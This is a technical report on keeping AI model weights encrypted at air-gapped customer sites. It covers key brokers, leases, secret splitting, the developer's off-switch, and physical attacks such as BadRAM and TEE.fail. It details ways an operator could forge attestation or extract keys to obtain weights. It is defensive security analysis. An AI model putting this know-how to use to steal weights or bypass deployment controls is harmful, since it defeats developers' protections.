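Changes to the developer's own image cause the same problem because a new image has a new measurement. The old image can pass D to the new one after checking the new image's evidence, or the developer can send a newly wrapped key with the new image. For most air-gapped sites, it seems safest to include a replacement key that only the updated machine can open in every delivery that contains firmware or an image. Someone at the site should confirm that the replacement works before deleting the old file.

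A sealed key has no expiry date. It can be unsealed for as long as the processor works and the software stays the same, and the developer can't revoke it remotely. The measured software therefore has to check a lease each time it unseals D, and use a hardware counter to detect whether the disk has been restored from an earlier copy. If the processor fails, the sealed key can't be recovered, and the site has to wait for a new one even if the lease has months left.

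### Single-use keys delivered in advance

The developer can also send the site a stock of keys, each good for one start. If the courier brings five, the site can restart the model five times before the next visit.

A key can be reused indefinitely unless whatever holds it limits its use, either by deleting it afterward or by keeping a count. If the developer wraps D with five different keys, K₁ to K₅, each recovers the same D, and K₁ works as well the tenth time as the first. Encrypting the weights separately for each start doesn't change this, and it multiplies the storage by five. An ordinary disk can't reliably enforce a limit, because the operator can copy it beforehand. An HSM can if the developer controls its settings, and so can measured software with a hardware counter.

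A site that stocks five keys and averages two unplanned restarts between courier visits has about a 1.7% chance of running short before the next visit, if the restarts happen independently. With eight visits a year and a full restock at each, it has about a one-in-eight chance of being locked out at some point in the year. Stocking ten keys reduces the chance of running short between visits to less than one in 100,000. But power cuts come in clusters, and a failing generator could use up ten keys in an afternoon, especially if the server starts automatically each time the power returns.

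A large stock of single-use keys lets a dishonest operator run the model for longer. Ten keys that each allow a week of running time add up to 70 days, which the developer can't revoke. A single key with no time limit lets the operator run the model until the next power cut. Single-use keys therefore make most sense as a supplement to a lease, which limits the total time while the keys limit the number of restarts. If the operator has used an unusually high number of keys, the developer has a reason to ask questions when the courier returns.

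### Cirrascale's appliance

In April 2026, Cirrascale, which runs AI servers for other businesses, announced an offering that seems incompatible with Google's heartbeat. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs that runs Gemini fully disconnected from the internet and Google's cloud.

Dave Driggers, Cirrascale's chief executive, told VentureBeat that Gemini is held only in volatile memory: "As soon as the power is off, the model is gone." If someone tampers with the machine's protection, the machine turns itself off, records the violation and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. To install a new version of Gemini, the customer briefly connects the server to Google over a private link. Customers who can never allow a connection get a new server, and Cirrascale wipes the old one.

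Cirrascale's offering is based on Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud (Cirrascale, 2026), which Google sells in connected and air-gapped editions. The evidence about which edition Cirrascale uses is mixed. On the day of Cirrascale's announcement, Sambi (2026) wrote for Google in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* that the air-gapped edition runs on hardware Google supplies and the connected edition on the customer's own. Driggers told VentureBeat that Cirrascale or its customer owns the hardware. Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) reports that Cirrascale gets the server from Dell and installs Google's software on it. These details match the connected edition, whose documented hardware is also a Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs.

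But according to Google's documentation, the connected edition would shut down half an hour after being disconnected. Cirrascale's announcement mentions both connected and fully air-gapped environments without stating which hardware goes with which. Cirrascale may have separate terms with Google for disconnected servers, or the disconnected version may be the air-gapped edition on hardware that Google has approved. VentureBeat's description may also combine details of the two editions. The connected edition is the more likely basis because of who owns the hardware, but a buyer who needs to run without a link should get written confirmation of how long the server can stay disconnected.

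It is unclear whether the server keeps an encrypted copy of the model on disk. If it doesn't, a disconnected customer needs a private link to Google or a replacement server to run the model again after a power cut. An encrypted copy seems more plausible, because Google's documented server has six large drives for the confidential VMs' data. Driggers's remark would then apply only to the readable weights, and the server would need a key at each start. To restart with no link, it must have a sealed key or a broker on site, and neither Driggers nor Cirrascale's announcement mentions one.

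### Google's air-gapped edition

Google has published much less about unlocking weights in its air-gapped edition. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that Gemini became generally available there in August 2025. Lagonsin's *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash was available there by the end of October 2026. Neither Lagonsin nor Sambi explains how a site gets its decryption key, how long the key lasts or what happens after a power cut. A fully disconnected site can't exchange heartbeats with Google, so the key, or a device that can release it, must already be on site.

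Google also sells a portable air-gapped appliance, and its documentation describes the keys that encrypt the customer's disks. Google Cloud ships these keys on separate USB security devices called YubiKeys, or the customer can store them in an HSM. They protect the data if the appliance is stolen, but they wouldn't keep a developer's weights from the customer, who holds the keys. The appliance's list of services doesn't include Gemini.

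The longest disconnection Google has announced for a future Gemini site is a year. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reported in November that Google plans to bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, a cloud that a local partner runs for customers in Europe and elsewhere. The partner can run that cloud for up to 12 months without a connection to Google, and can block updates. Google hasn't given a launch date. The 12 months apply to the cloud as a whole, so permission to run Gemini could expire sooner. If it lasted the full year, the partner could keep using the model for up to 12 months after Google withdrew permission, compared with 30 minutes on a connected customer's server.

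## Who runs the key broker

An air-gapped site needs either its own key broker or a standing permission left by the developer, such as a sealed key with a lease. Either way, the site operator, whom the encryption has to keep out, controls the building that holds the means of unlocking the weights.

A standing permission works well for one server that rarely changes. It covers only the chip and software the developer named when granting it, so a new server or a new image has to wait for a courier. A larger site needs a program that can make new decisions on site, and someone has to administer it.

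### What a broker's administrator can change

Trustee, the open-source software that NVIDIA and Red Hat both build on, keeps the broker separate from the verifier. According to Red Hat, the broker relies on the verifier's result instead of checking evidence itself.

An administrator who controls Trustee could release a key without breaking any encryption. The administrator could load a policy that approves every request, or replace the verifier with a program that always reports success. Adding one hash to the reference values is probably the hardest method to notice. If the hash belongs to a virtual machine that copies the weights to a disk, that machine's evidence is genuine and matches the reference values, and the release looks ordinary in the logs.

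*Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), by kvant, a cloud company that builds on Trustee, points out that genuine evidence doesn't establish trust in the workload. That trust depends on the reference values and the policy, so whoever can change either decides who gets the weights.

Red Hat places Trustee on a "trusted side", apart from the machines it checks. In one of Red Hat's examples, a customer uses Trustee to keep secrets from the host of a public cloud, so it makes sense for the customer to administer it. But when the secrets belong to a model's developer, the customer's staff are among the people who shouldn't have them. If the customer's administrators install and run Trustee in the usual way, they can give themselves the key to the weights.

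### Five arrangements

The table compares five ways of running the broker. It assumes that the protected hardware works as its makers intend.

| Who runs the broker | What the site operator can do alone | Who updates the policy | What one dishonest administrator can release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, remotely | Cut the link or the power | Developer, at once while the link is up | At the developer: the keys for every site |
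| Developer, through a locked broker on site | Cut the power; withhold new policies | Developer, by signed file | At the site: nothing. At the developer: a policy that approves a hostile image, if someone takes it to the site |
| Integrator or hardware supplier | Cut the power; withhold new policies | Integrator, on the developer's instructions | At the integrator: the keys for every site it serves |
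| Customer | Approve any image and release the key | Customer | At the site: the key |
| Split authority | Cut the power; withhold new policies | Any two of three parties | Nothing without a second party |

The remote broker gives the developer the most control, but an isolated site can use it only before isolation begins. After that, the site depends on whatever permission the developer granted beforehand.

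A locked broker on site can run in an HSM or a confidential VM. An HSM keeps its keys through a power cut, but an ordinary HSM can't evaluate attestation evidence and accepts requests from any program with the right credentials. If the verifier runs on an ordinary server, the operator can alter it to approve everything, and the HSM will then unwrap the key for anyone. A confidential VM can run the full verifier, but it loses its memory when the power goes off.

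A confidential VM and an HSM work better together. The VM can run the verifier, and the HSM can hold the wrapping key K and the hardware counter. The HSM must then accept requests only from that verifier. Some HSMs can also run custom code, which would remove the need for a separate verifier if the verifier's code fits.

An integrator can send people to the site who may have security clearances that the developer's staff lack. But it wants the customer's future business, and it may hold keys for several developers at once. The virtual-machine edition of NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* bars the supplier of the confidential-computing software from having production keys unless it explicitly operates a trusted key-release service. A developer who uses an integrator should state that role in the contract and specify who at the integrator can change a policy.

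Letting the customer run the broker protects the weights from outsiders, but not from the customer. This arrangement may be acceptable for a government laboratory that the developer already trusts. The laboratory can give the broker to one team and the servers to another, so that the person with the key cannot access the encrypted files. This would stop one rogue employee, but not a manager with authority over both teams.

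Separate keys for each site let the developer withdraw permission from one site while the others continue. They do little to limit the damage from a theft, because every site has the same weights and a thief needs to take them from only one.

### NVIDIA's reference architecture

In 2026 NVIDIA published a reference architecture for running proprietary models on customers' own machines. It has two editions, one for virtual machines and one for Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across a group of servers. NVIDIA says the goal is for the developer to retain "exclusive control of model weights" while the customer controls the data.

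NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* defines four parties: the model provider (the developer), the enterprise data owner, the platform operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software. The model provider runs the verifier, reference-value service and key-release service, or contracts someone else to do so. At an isolated site, the data owner and the platform operator are often the same organisation.

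The Kubernetes edition of NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* adds a "key-release authority", which owns the reference values, verifier policy, release policy and HSM configuration. By default, this party doesn't administer the servers. NVIDIA doesn't specify which company should fill the role. In the version built with Fortanix, NVIDIA leaves who owns each part to be decided for each deployment, though the developer controls the model-key policy and the customer controls infrastructure and availability.

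NVIDIA's assignments are less clear for two of the components:

- **Reference values.** The developer defines the approved measurements and the key-release authority owns them. But in the Kubernetes release sequence, NVIDIA has the software supplier and the platform operator register the values. If the platform operator can register a value without the developer's signature, it can approve its own image.
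- **Collateral cache.** NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* assigns the cache to the software supplier and the key-release authority. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists it among the network and storage settings that belong to the platform operator and the security team.

The cache matters less than the reference values because the chip makers sign the cached files. The reference values have that protection only if the developer signs them and the verifier checks the signature.

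#### The release sequence and its failure rules

The virtual-machine edition follows the same order as the connected start described earlier, except that the developer first loads the keys and release policy into a key-management system on the customer's premises. The broker, which NVIDIA treats as part of that system, confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result before it sends the key.

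After loading the keys and policy, the developer has no role in a normal start, which suits an isolated site. But the sequence has no step for the developer to check the key-management system before giving it the keys, even though the customer's staff may have installed it.

When something goes wrong, the architecture generally favours protecting the weights over keeping the model running. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists the expected results:

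| Event | Required result |
|---|---|
| Collateral is missing or out of date | Attestation fails, and the broker doesn't release the key |
| The broker or the key-management system is down | The workload doesn't start |
| The image or launch settings differ from the approved build | The workload gets no key |
| A GPU is not in confidential mode | The launch, attestation or key release fails |
| The developer disables the model key | Decryption fails at the next start |

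NVIDIA also has a rule for emergency ("break-glass") access. The platform operator can restart, delete or replace a workload to restore service, but does not get readable keys or access to the protected machine. If the repair changes a measured component, NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* requires someone to review, approve and register the new measurement before key release resumes.

That approval might take an afternoon at a connected site. At an air-gapped site with a courier every 45 days, the request leaves with the next courier and the approval comes back with the one after. An administrator who replaces faulty firmware could therefore lose access to the model for 45 to 90 days, even if the repair was correct.

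NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* recommends preserving the old measurements when the guest software changes, so that administrators can go back to the earlier version. This would help an isolated site a lot, but the operator could also use an old approved version after researchers find a flaw in it. The developer should therefore give each old measurement an expiry date in the signed policy. Where possible, the policy should also approve the next firmware version before anyone needs it.

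#### Disconnected sites and unresolved questions

NVIDIA's architecture has little specific advice for disconnected sites. It calls for air-gapped sites to store GPU reference manifests in advance and allows a local cache in place of NVIDIA's online collateral service. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* requires each deployment to define how it handles expiry and revocation, but suggests no age limit for a site that depends on couriers. Applied literally, the rule on expired collateral would block restarts between deliveries.

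NVIDIA's *Limitations and Open Questions* page in the Kubernetes edition, last updated on June 1, 2026, lists no open questions. It mentions limits on container runtimes and server configurations and links to another document for the details.

According to the configuration template, the first general release, from May 2026, doesn't cover running Trustee with backup copies or connecting it to an external key-management system. The open-source version also excludes the key vault, for which NVIDIA requires a hardware-backed product. These are the gaps that matter most to an isolated site, and they mean a developer has to design much of the on-site broker itself or buy it from a company such as Fortanix.

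### Who checks the broker

The on-site broker decides which machines may have a key. It needs K before it can release anything, but the developer shouldn't send K to a program that nobody has checked. A second verifier on site could check the broker, but someone would then have to check that verifier, and adding a third would leave the same problem.

The chain can end with a check that takes place where the site operator has no control. The simplest place is the developer's own workshop, before the server leaves for the site. This sequence uses an AMD server with the broker in a confidential VM:

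1. The developer builds a broker image. It contains the verifier, the chip makers' root certificates and the public half of the key that the developer uses to sign policies. The developer calculates the image's expected measurement.
2. Staff start the image on the server they are going to ship. The broker creates its own key pair in protected memory.
3. A separate verifier at the workshop, with an internet link and current collateral, sends a nonce. The server's processor signs evidence that contains the broker's measurement, the nonce and a hash of the broker's public key.
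4. The workshop verifier checks the evidence. Staff also confirm that the chip identifier in it belongs to the server in front of them.
5. The developer encrypts K with the broker's public key and signs policy number 1. The policy lists the approved images, chips and patch levels, and has an expiry date.
6. The broker decrypts K and checks the signature on the policy. It seals K so that only this chip, running this broker image, can recover it, and uses a hardware counter to protect its record of the policy number.
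7. Staff test the broker with a harmless key. An approved virtual machine should receive the key, and an altered one should not. NVIDIA includes the same pair of tests in its architecture.
8. The server goes to the site, where it checks the machines that run the model and gives them D.

No further check is needed after step 4, because the developer trusts its own verifier, its own staff and the chip maker's root certificate. Nobody at the customer's site has to vouch for the broker. A broker doesn't need GPUs, so it can run on a small server whose processor supports confidential VMs.

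The site operator can't replace the policy-signing key, because the public half is part of the measured image. Changing it would change the measurement, and the sealed copy of K would no longer open. The policy's number and expiry date limit the use of old or withheld policies, as they do for revocation lists, as long as the broker has an accurate enough date.

The image must also block other ways of changing the rules. Trustee can use an administrator's key pair, and NVIDIA describes the command-line client as mainly a configuration tool. A developer adapting Trustee should put only its own administrator key in the image, or remove remote administration and accept only signed policy files.

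Step 6 has to be different on Intel servers because TDX has no built-in sealing keys. The broker can keep K in an HSM instead, but the developer has to pair the two at the workshop. The broker needs a credential that the HSM recognises and that survives a power cut. If the credential is stored on an ordinary disk, the operator can copy it and impersonate the broker. An HSM that can check the broker's evidence itself would avoid this problem. AMD hardware therefore seems simpler for the broker, even at a site where the model runs on Intel servers.

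If the server is already behind an air gap, a courier can carry its evidence out and bring K back, encrypted for that broker. The broker must keep its private key until K arrives. If it holds the key only in memory and the power fails before then, it loses the key and can't decrypt K.

None of these checks would help if the operator could forge the hardware evidence itself, which is a question of physical access.

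### Splitting a key between three parties

After provisioning, the greatest human risk is probably at the developer. One employee with a copy of K could open every encrypted file that depends on it. An employee with the policy-signing key could approve a hostile image. A 2-of-3 scheme reduces both risks by requiring any two of three holders to act together.

As a small example, suppose a developer uses Adi Shamir's 1979 method to split the secret number 42 into three shares. The developer picks a random number, here 30, and calculates 42 + 30x for x = 1, 2 and 3, subtracting 97 whenever a result reaches 97. The shares are 72, 5 and 35.

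Anyone with the first two shares can find the secret. Subtracting the first share from the second gives 5 − 72 = −67, which becomes 30 after adding 97. Subtracting 30 from the first share gives the secret, 42. The first share alone reveals nothing about the secret, because each of the 97 possible secrets could produce that share with some choice of random number. A real system works the same way, with a 32-byte key and a prime much larger than 97.

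Who holds the shares matters more than how many are needed to recover K. If the developer, the integrator and the customer each hold one share, the integrator and the customer can unlock the weights without the developer. A developer mainly worried about theft could instead give one share to each of two departments of its own and a third to the integrator. The customer then has no share, and no single employee at either company can recover K.

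The split also protects against lost shares. Suppose each holder independently has a 2% chance of turning dishonest and a 5% chance of losing its share.

| Scheme | Chance that dishonest holders can recover the key | Chance that the key is lost |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 2% | 5% |
| Both of two holders | 0.04% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three holders | 0.12% | 0.7% |

The percentages are illustrative, and holders who work in the same office are not independent. But the figures show why 2-of-3 is attractive at an isolated site, where replacing a lost key could take two courier journeys.

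Whoever combines the shares learns K, so the holders should combine them only inside the broker's protected memory. In step 5 of the provisioning sequence, each holder would check the broker's evidence and then encrypt its share with the broker's public key. Each holder should make its own check, because if all three relied on one company's verifier, a dishonest administrator there could persuade them to send their shares to a fake broker.

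Splitting K doesn't control what happens after the broker has it, so policy changes need a separate 2-of-3 rule. The broker image can contain each holder's public key and accept a new policy only with valid signatures from two holders. The holders never have to bring their private signing keys together, and they can sign at different times and places before the courier leaves.

Trustee can already divide the work between two organisations, but a site must still trust both. In the passport model, one Trustee checks the evidence and issues a token, and a second Trustee exchanges the token for the secret. Red Hat recommends this when separate entities handle the two jobs. However, a dishonest administrator of the first Trustee can issue a false token, and one in charge of the second can release the secret without a token. To prevent both, a site would need two independent verifiers that must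 agree, and it would have to split the key so that neither organisation holds all of it.

A site shouldn't need the shares every time its power fails. If K is sealed on the server or held in an HSM, the broker can restart by itself, and the share holders are needed only for a new broker, key or policy. If the developer requires shares at every restart, an air-gapped site will have to keep share holders on the premises.

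### What companies have disclosed

Several companies sell or use this kind of protection, but they have published few details about who controls the keys.

NVIDIA reports that Dell and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, use confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights and customers' data on customers' premises. NVIDIA doesn't say who runs the key broker or whether the system can work without a connection. It has tested the Fortanix version of its architecture on Dell servers with eight Blackwell GPUs, but that doesn't show that SpaceXAI uses Fortanix.

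Deepgram, which makes voice AI, works with Fortanix. According to NVIDIA, the two companies keep Deepgram's weights and customers' audio encrypted during inference at regulated sites. ElevenLabs, another voice AI company, also uses Fortanix's software. One of its engineers says in a statement on Fortanix's website that the software lets organisations in government, healthcare and finance run ElevenLabs models on their own servers.

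Fortanix (2025) announced the product, a joint platform with NVIDIA, in October 2025. Fortanix offers the HSM that stores the keys as an online service or on the customer's premises, and only the on-premises option could work at an air-gapped site. The HSM is certified under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard, at Level 3, which includes protection against physical tampering.

Fortanix describes the key that encrypts the model as "non-exportable", but also says the HSM releases encryption keys to the verified machine. Envelope encryption would explain how both statements can be true. The HSM could keep K permanently and use it to unwrap D, which then goes to the confidential VM. A developer should ask Fortanix to confirm this, because D alone is enough to decrypt the weights.

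The developer should also ask who administers the on-premises HSM. NVIDIA calls production deployments of Fortanix's software "customer-managed" but gives the developer control of the model-key policy. Both can be true if the customer maintains the machines and only the developer's credentials can change the policy. If the customer can also reset those credentials, the arrangement is closer to a customer-run broker.

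Less is public about classified government networks. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, last reviewed in April 2026, lists the services that the US Defense Department has provisionally authorised at Impact Level 6, its level for information classified up to Secret. They include Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash, a key-management service and HSMs. Google doesn't say whether the HSMs protect Gemini's weights or only the customer's data, or who could authorise a key release. The authorisation shows that a frontier developer's models can run on such a network, but not which of the five arrangements the network uses.

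NVIDIA also promotes a setup called Confidential Bare-Metal, in which an AI developer operates and verifies dedicated servers itself and the infrastructure provider has no access. The customer's administrators then don't control the machines that run the model. But at a classified site, the developer would need staff with clearances, and the customer would have to let another company run computers inside its air gap.

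### The dispute over the off-switch

A developer who controls the release policy can stop the model. NVIDIA's architecture requires the model's next start to fail once the developer disables its key. Yet NVIDIA's *Conclusion* makes the platform operator responsible for the deployment's service level. The operator can therefore promise its users a reliable service even though the developer, a different company, can end it.

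A customer has good reasons to object. The developer might use the off-switch as leverage in a dispute over price or permitted uses, or a government might order the developer to use it. The developer could also go bankrupt, retire the model or make a mistake. A military base or hospital may have paid for an isolated system so that nobody outside could interrupt it. NVIDIA says confidential computing protects both sides, while a hosted service favours the developer and open weights favour the customer. That comparison covers the secrecy of the model and the data, but not the customer's ability to keep using the model.

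The developer can reply that if it kept no control, it would probably offer the customer only a hosted service or nothing. A permission that never ends would also leave the weights on old servers after the manufacturers had stopped fixing flaws, and a thief with unlimited time needs to find only one flaw. The developer can't send a stop command across an air gap. It can only decline to renew a lease, so a customer with 60 days left has up to 60 days to negotiate or find a replacement.

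That reply is persuasive about theft but weaker about other disputes. To protect the weights, the developer must control which software and hardware can receive the key, but it doesn't need the power to end the service over an unpaid invoice. A contract could limit the reasons for refusing renewal and require notice, though an air-gapped customer may not want to rely on a court to enforce it while its model is locked.

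The release policy can enforce part of the compromise. It could always require the developer's signature to approve new images, but let the customer and the integrator together extend an existing lease for a fixed period once the integrator has confirmed that the servers have current security patches. The model would then keep running if the developer disappeared, and neither the customer nor the integrator could approve software that copies the weights.

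The developer could also place a signed lease extension in escrow with an independent company, which would release it if the developer goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. This is safer for the developer than putting a share of K in escrow, because an extension only lets approved software keep running, whereas enough shares would reveal the key. Escrow also leaves the decision to someone outside the dispute. The customer would still have to trust the escrow company to act in time, so an air-gapped site should receive the encrypted extension in advance and need only a short code from the escrow company to activate it.

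## What physical access does to attestation

Everything so far depends on the processor keeping its signing key and its guests' memory secret. Since late 2024, researchers have shown that someone who can open a server may be able to break both protections with equipment costing about $10 to $1,000. The operator of an isolated site can open the server at any time. Intel and AMD say their products don't promise to prevent most of these attacks.

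### Attacks on server memory

A processor stores a confidential VM's data encrypted on ordinary memory modules. BadRAM, an attack made public in December 2024, broke the attestation of AMD's SEV-SNP. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) reports that an attacker needs access to a memory module only once. On Intel processors, the attack revealed patterns of memory access but no data, according to heise online's *BadRAM*.

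AMD responded in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* with new firmware and an attestation report flag that shows whether the machine has checked its memory since the last reset. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers confirmed the updates work. A developer's release policy should require that flag. AMD also recommends memory modules that lock their settings. With other modules, control of the operating system can be enough for the attack, so the developer should specify the modules as well as the processor.

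Battering RAM (2025) works despite those fixes. Researchers at KU Leuven and elsewhere used it to extract data from servers with DDR4 memory, the previous generation. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack can also corrupt protected memory or replace it with old contents.

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, exposed the attestation key of a server that used Intel's SGX, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The same group extended the work to current DDR5 servers and to TDX, and named the new attack TEE.fail. (TEE, short for trusted execution environment, is the general term for protection such as SGX enclaves and confidential VMs.) Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *Poster*, a conference summary of TEE.fail, that they took attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel rated fully up to date. On AMD's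 newest servers, they extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential VM, but not the chip's own attestation key.

Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel. A site operator already has that control. Estimates of the time needed range from three minutes, in the account Schneier quotes, to about 15 minutes, in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

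An attacker needs only the 32-byte data key D to decrypt the copy of the weights already on the site's disks. Copying the weights themselves from memory would be hard, because they take up hundreds of gigabytes and the TEE.fail equipment observes only part of a server's memory.

### Findings from 2026

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) showed that software alone can extract the root secret of AMD's third-generation EPYC ("Milan") processors. The chip derives the VCEK for every firmware version from that secret. Anyone who has the secret can sign as any version, so a minimum patch level in the release policy has no effect on that chip. If the software sealed D with a key derived from the same secret, the operator could probably unseal D too.

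The operator can carry out the attack by controlling the server's firmware, without opening the case. AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack depends on an earlier flaw that it had already disclosed. Shen and Qin note that the code with the earlier flaw is permanent and doesn't prevent a return to old firmware. A developer should therefore not ship weights to Milan servers.

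AMD's August 2026 notice, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, discloses another flaw, which could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor, the part of the chip that signs attestation reports. AMD considers the flaw outside its threat model but fixed it. The notice refers to the same numbered flag as the BadRAM fix and says the Milan update leaves the bootloader's version number unchanged. A developer should ask AMD how a verifier can tell a server with the new fix from one that has only the BadRAM fix.

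In Fabricked, another 2026 attack, a host that controls the firmware can read a confidential VM's memory and forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*.

| Attack | Main platforms affected | Equipment | Access | Chip maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | AMD SEV-SNP, third- and fourth-generation EPYC | About $10 | A memory module, once | Firmware fix and a flag in the report |
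| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | The motherboard, briefly or with limited access | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, third-generation Xeon with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The server's memory | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, fourth-generation Xeon to Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP, Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | The server's memory, plus control of the kernel | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
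| Shen and Qin's attack | AMD SEV-SNP, third-generation EPYC | None | Control of the firmware | No further action |
| Security processor flaw | AMD EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series | Not in AMD's notice | Physical | Firmware fix |

### What the chip makers exclude

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In its responses, AMD gave the same reason for not planning to fix Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

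It hasn't always been clear to buyers which physical attacks are covered. In a white paper on TDX, Intel says the technology strengthens a virtual machine's defence against limited physical attacks on memory, including some active ones. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrower current position, in which memory encryption counters passive attacks, such as reading a module after removing it, but the chip makers exclude active tampering with a running machine.

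A software update can't remove the weakness. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's older SGX for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel weakened the encryption in the server version so that it could protect up to a terabyte, and told the researchers that microcode can't change the encryption hardware. De Meulemeester and Wilke list two lasting remedies: stronger cryptography and memory built more closely into the processor. Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned the first, and the second limits how much memory a server can have.

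Excluding physical attacks is defensible for a public cloud, because the cloud company guards the building and its customers mainly fear its software and its administrators. At an isolated site, the people with physical access to the hardware are the ones the encryption is meant to keep out.

### Why a leaked attestation key is worse than a leaked memory

Leaked memory exposes whatever it held at the time. If that includes D, the developer has lost one model. A leaked attestation key is worse, because its holder can sign false evidence for machines that have no protection at all. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the TEE.fail researchers forged TDX evidence with nonsensical measurements, and that the evidence passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

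A forger who wants model weights would fill in the developer's approved measurements instead. The key broker would then send D to an unprotected server. The chip that supplied the attestation key could be in another country, and its owner wouldn't need to touch it again. The same attestation key would also work for the next model, and for other developers who accept that chip.

Revocation is the usual remedy, but it begins only when someone reports the theft of a key. Intel could act after TEE.fail because the researchers reported the attack, but an operator who extracts a key for private use won't report it. Even after a report, an isolated verifier has to wait for the new revocation list, and AMD can't revoke a single chip.

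Someone could also steal the key from a processor months or years before its new owner installs it, for example if the processor is second-hand, as Elod points out in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's forum. Locking the server in a cage afterwards wouldn't help. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) suggests resetting a platform's stored secrets at deployment, using facilities such as Intel's SGX Factory Reset. Even after a reset, the stolen key could still match a list of approved machines if the list uses a permanent chip identifier. New processors bought directly from the manufacturer, and kept sealed from then on, seem safer.

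### GPU evidence that depends on the processor

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's check without breaking an NVIDIA GPU. They took genuine GPU evidence from a different computer and presented it as their own, alongside forged processor evidence. This let them run workloads with no protection.

An operator who can forge the processor's quote can defeat the method of tying a GPU to a confidential VM through a hash in that quote. The operator can insert the hash of any GPU's report, even if the approved software never ran. Putting the GPU verifier inside the developer's image doesn't help, because the operator can also forge the measurements that show the verifier is present.

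Even with a list of approved GPUs, an operator can obtain real evidence from one of them and decrypt the weights on an ordinary server next to it. GPU attestation is therefore only as trustworthy as the processor's key.

TEE.fail gives a modest reason to prefer recent AMD processors with current firmware as hosts, because the researchers didn't obtain the key that signs attestation reports on AMD. Sakurai identifies the underlying difference, which is that Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory. But secrets inside an AMD virtual machine, including D, are still exposed.

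### Defences at the site

The cheapest defence is a list of permitted machines that the developer draws up before shipment. The chip maker's certificate ties each attestation key to one chip's identity, so an attacker can't use a key stolen from a server elsewhere to impersonate one on the list. In Sakurai's proposal, an organisation signs a certificate for each of its own chips. This works with both Intel and AMD processors, and the check added about 5 milliseconds on Intel. The organisation can also withdraw its approval of a machine without waiting for the chip maker, which is especially useful on AMD, though a courier must still deliver notice of the withdrawal to an isolated broker.

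Intel is developing a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which an owner's signed statement names a particular machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) gives these statements a default lifetime of five years but recommends shorter periods, because the format has no built-in way to revoke a statement.

An ownership statement suits a cloud customer who trusts the cloud company and wants to know that a machine is in that company's data centre. At an isolated site, a customer's signature on its own servers is no evidence of what the customer might do to them. The developer should itself sign the list, using identifiers that its staff read in its own workshop. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, announced a tool that extracts these identifiers from platform manifests, certificates and quotes.

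If a broker serves only the listed servers at its own site, the operator has few useful chips to attack. Limiting the number of key releases adds much less protection, because one release to the wrong machine is enough to expose the weights. A list does not protect against tampering with a listed machine, a case that Sakurai excludes and leaves to the organisation's physical security.

Tamper-evident seals show that someone has opened a server, but only when someone inspects them. If the developer's inspector comes every 45 days, the operator could have the weights for up to 45 days before the inspector finds out. Seals still discourage an operator with a contract to lose, if the inspector works for the developer and can recognise a replaced seal.

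A tamper-responding enclosure typically cuts the power and erases secrets automatically when someone opens it. It needs a battery, because an intruder may open the server while it is off. Erasing D isn't enough, because the processor's attestation key survives, and an operator could later extract it and forge evidence for a chip that is still on the list. The broker should therefore also require a second secret that the enclosure holds and erases when opened.

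The broker's server needs the same protection, because it holds the wrapping key K. A confidential VM alone won't keep K from an operator who can carry out the TEE.fail attack. The protection complicates maintenance, because a failed fan or a faulty sensor can lock the site out of its model. The site would therefore need a sealed spare. Cirrascale's self-disabling appliance has the same drawback.

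Guards and separate duties work well against a lone insider. TEE.fail requires both physical access and control of the kernel, so if a site keeps its system administrators out of the server room and gives its technicians no passwords, two people would have to conspire. A manager who directs the administrators, technicians and guards can still arrange the attack.

| Defence | Key stolen from an unlisted machine | BadRAM on a listed machine | Battering RAM on a listed machine | WireTap or TEE.fail on a listed machine |
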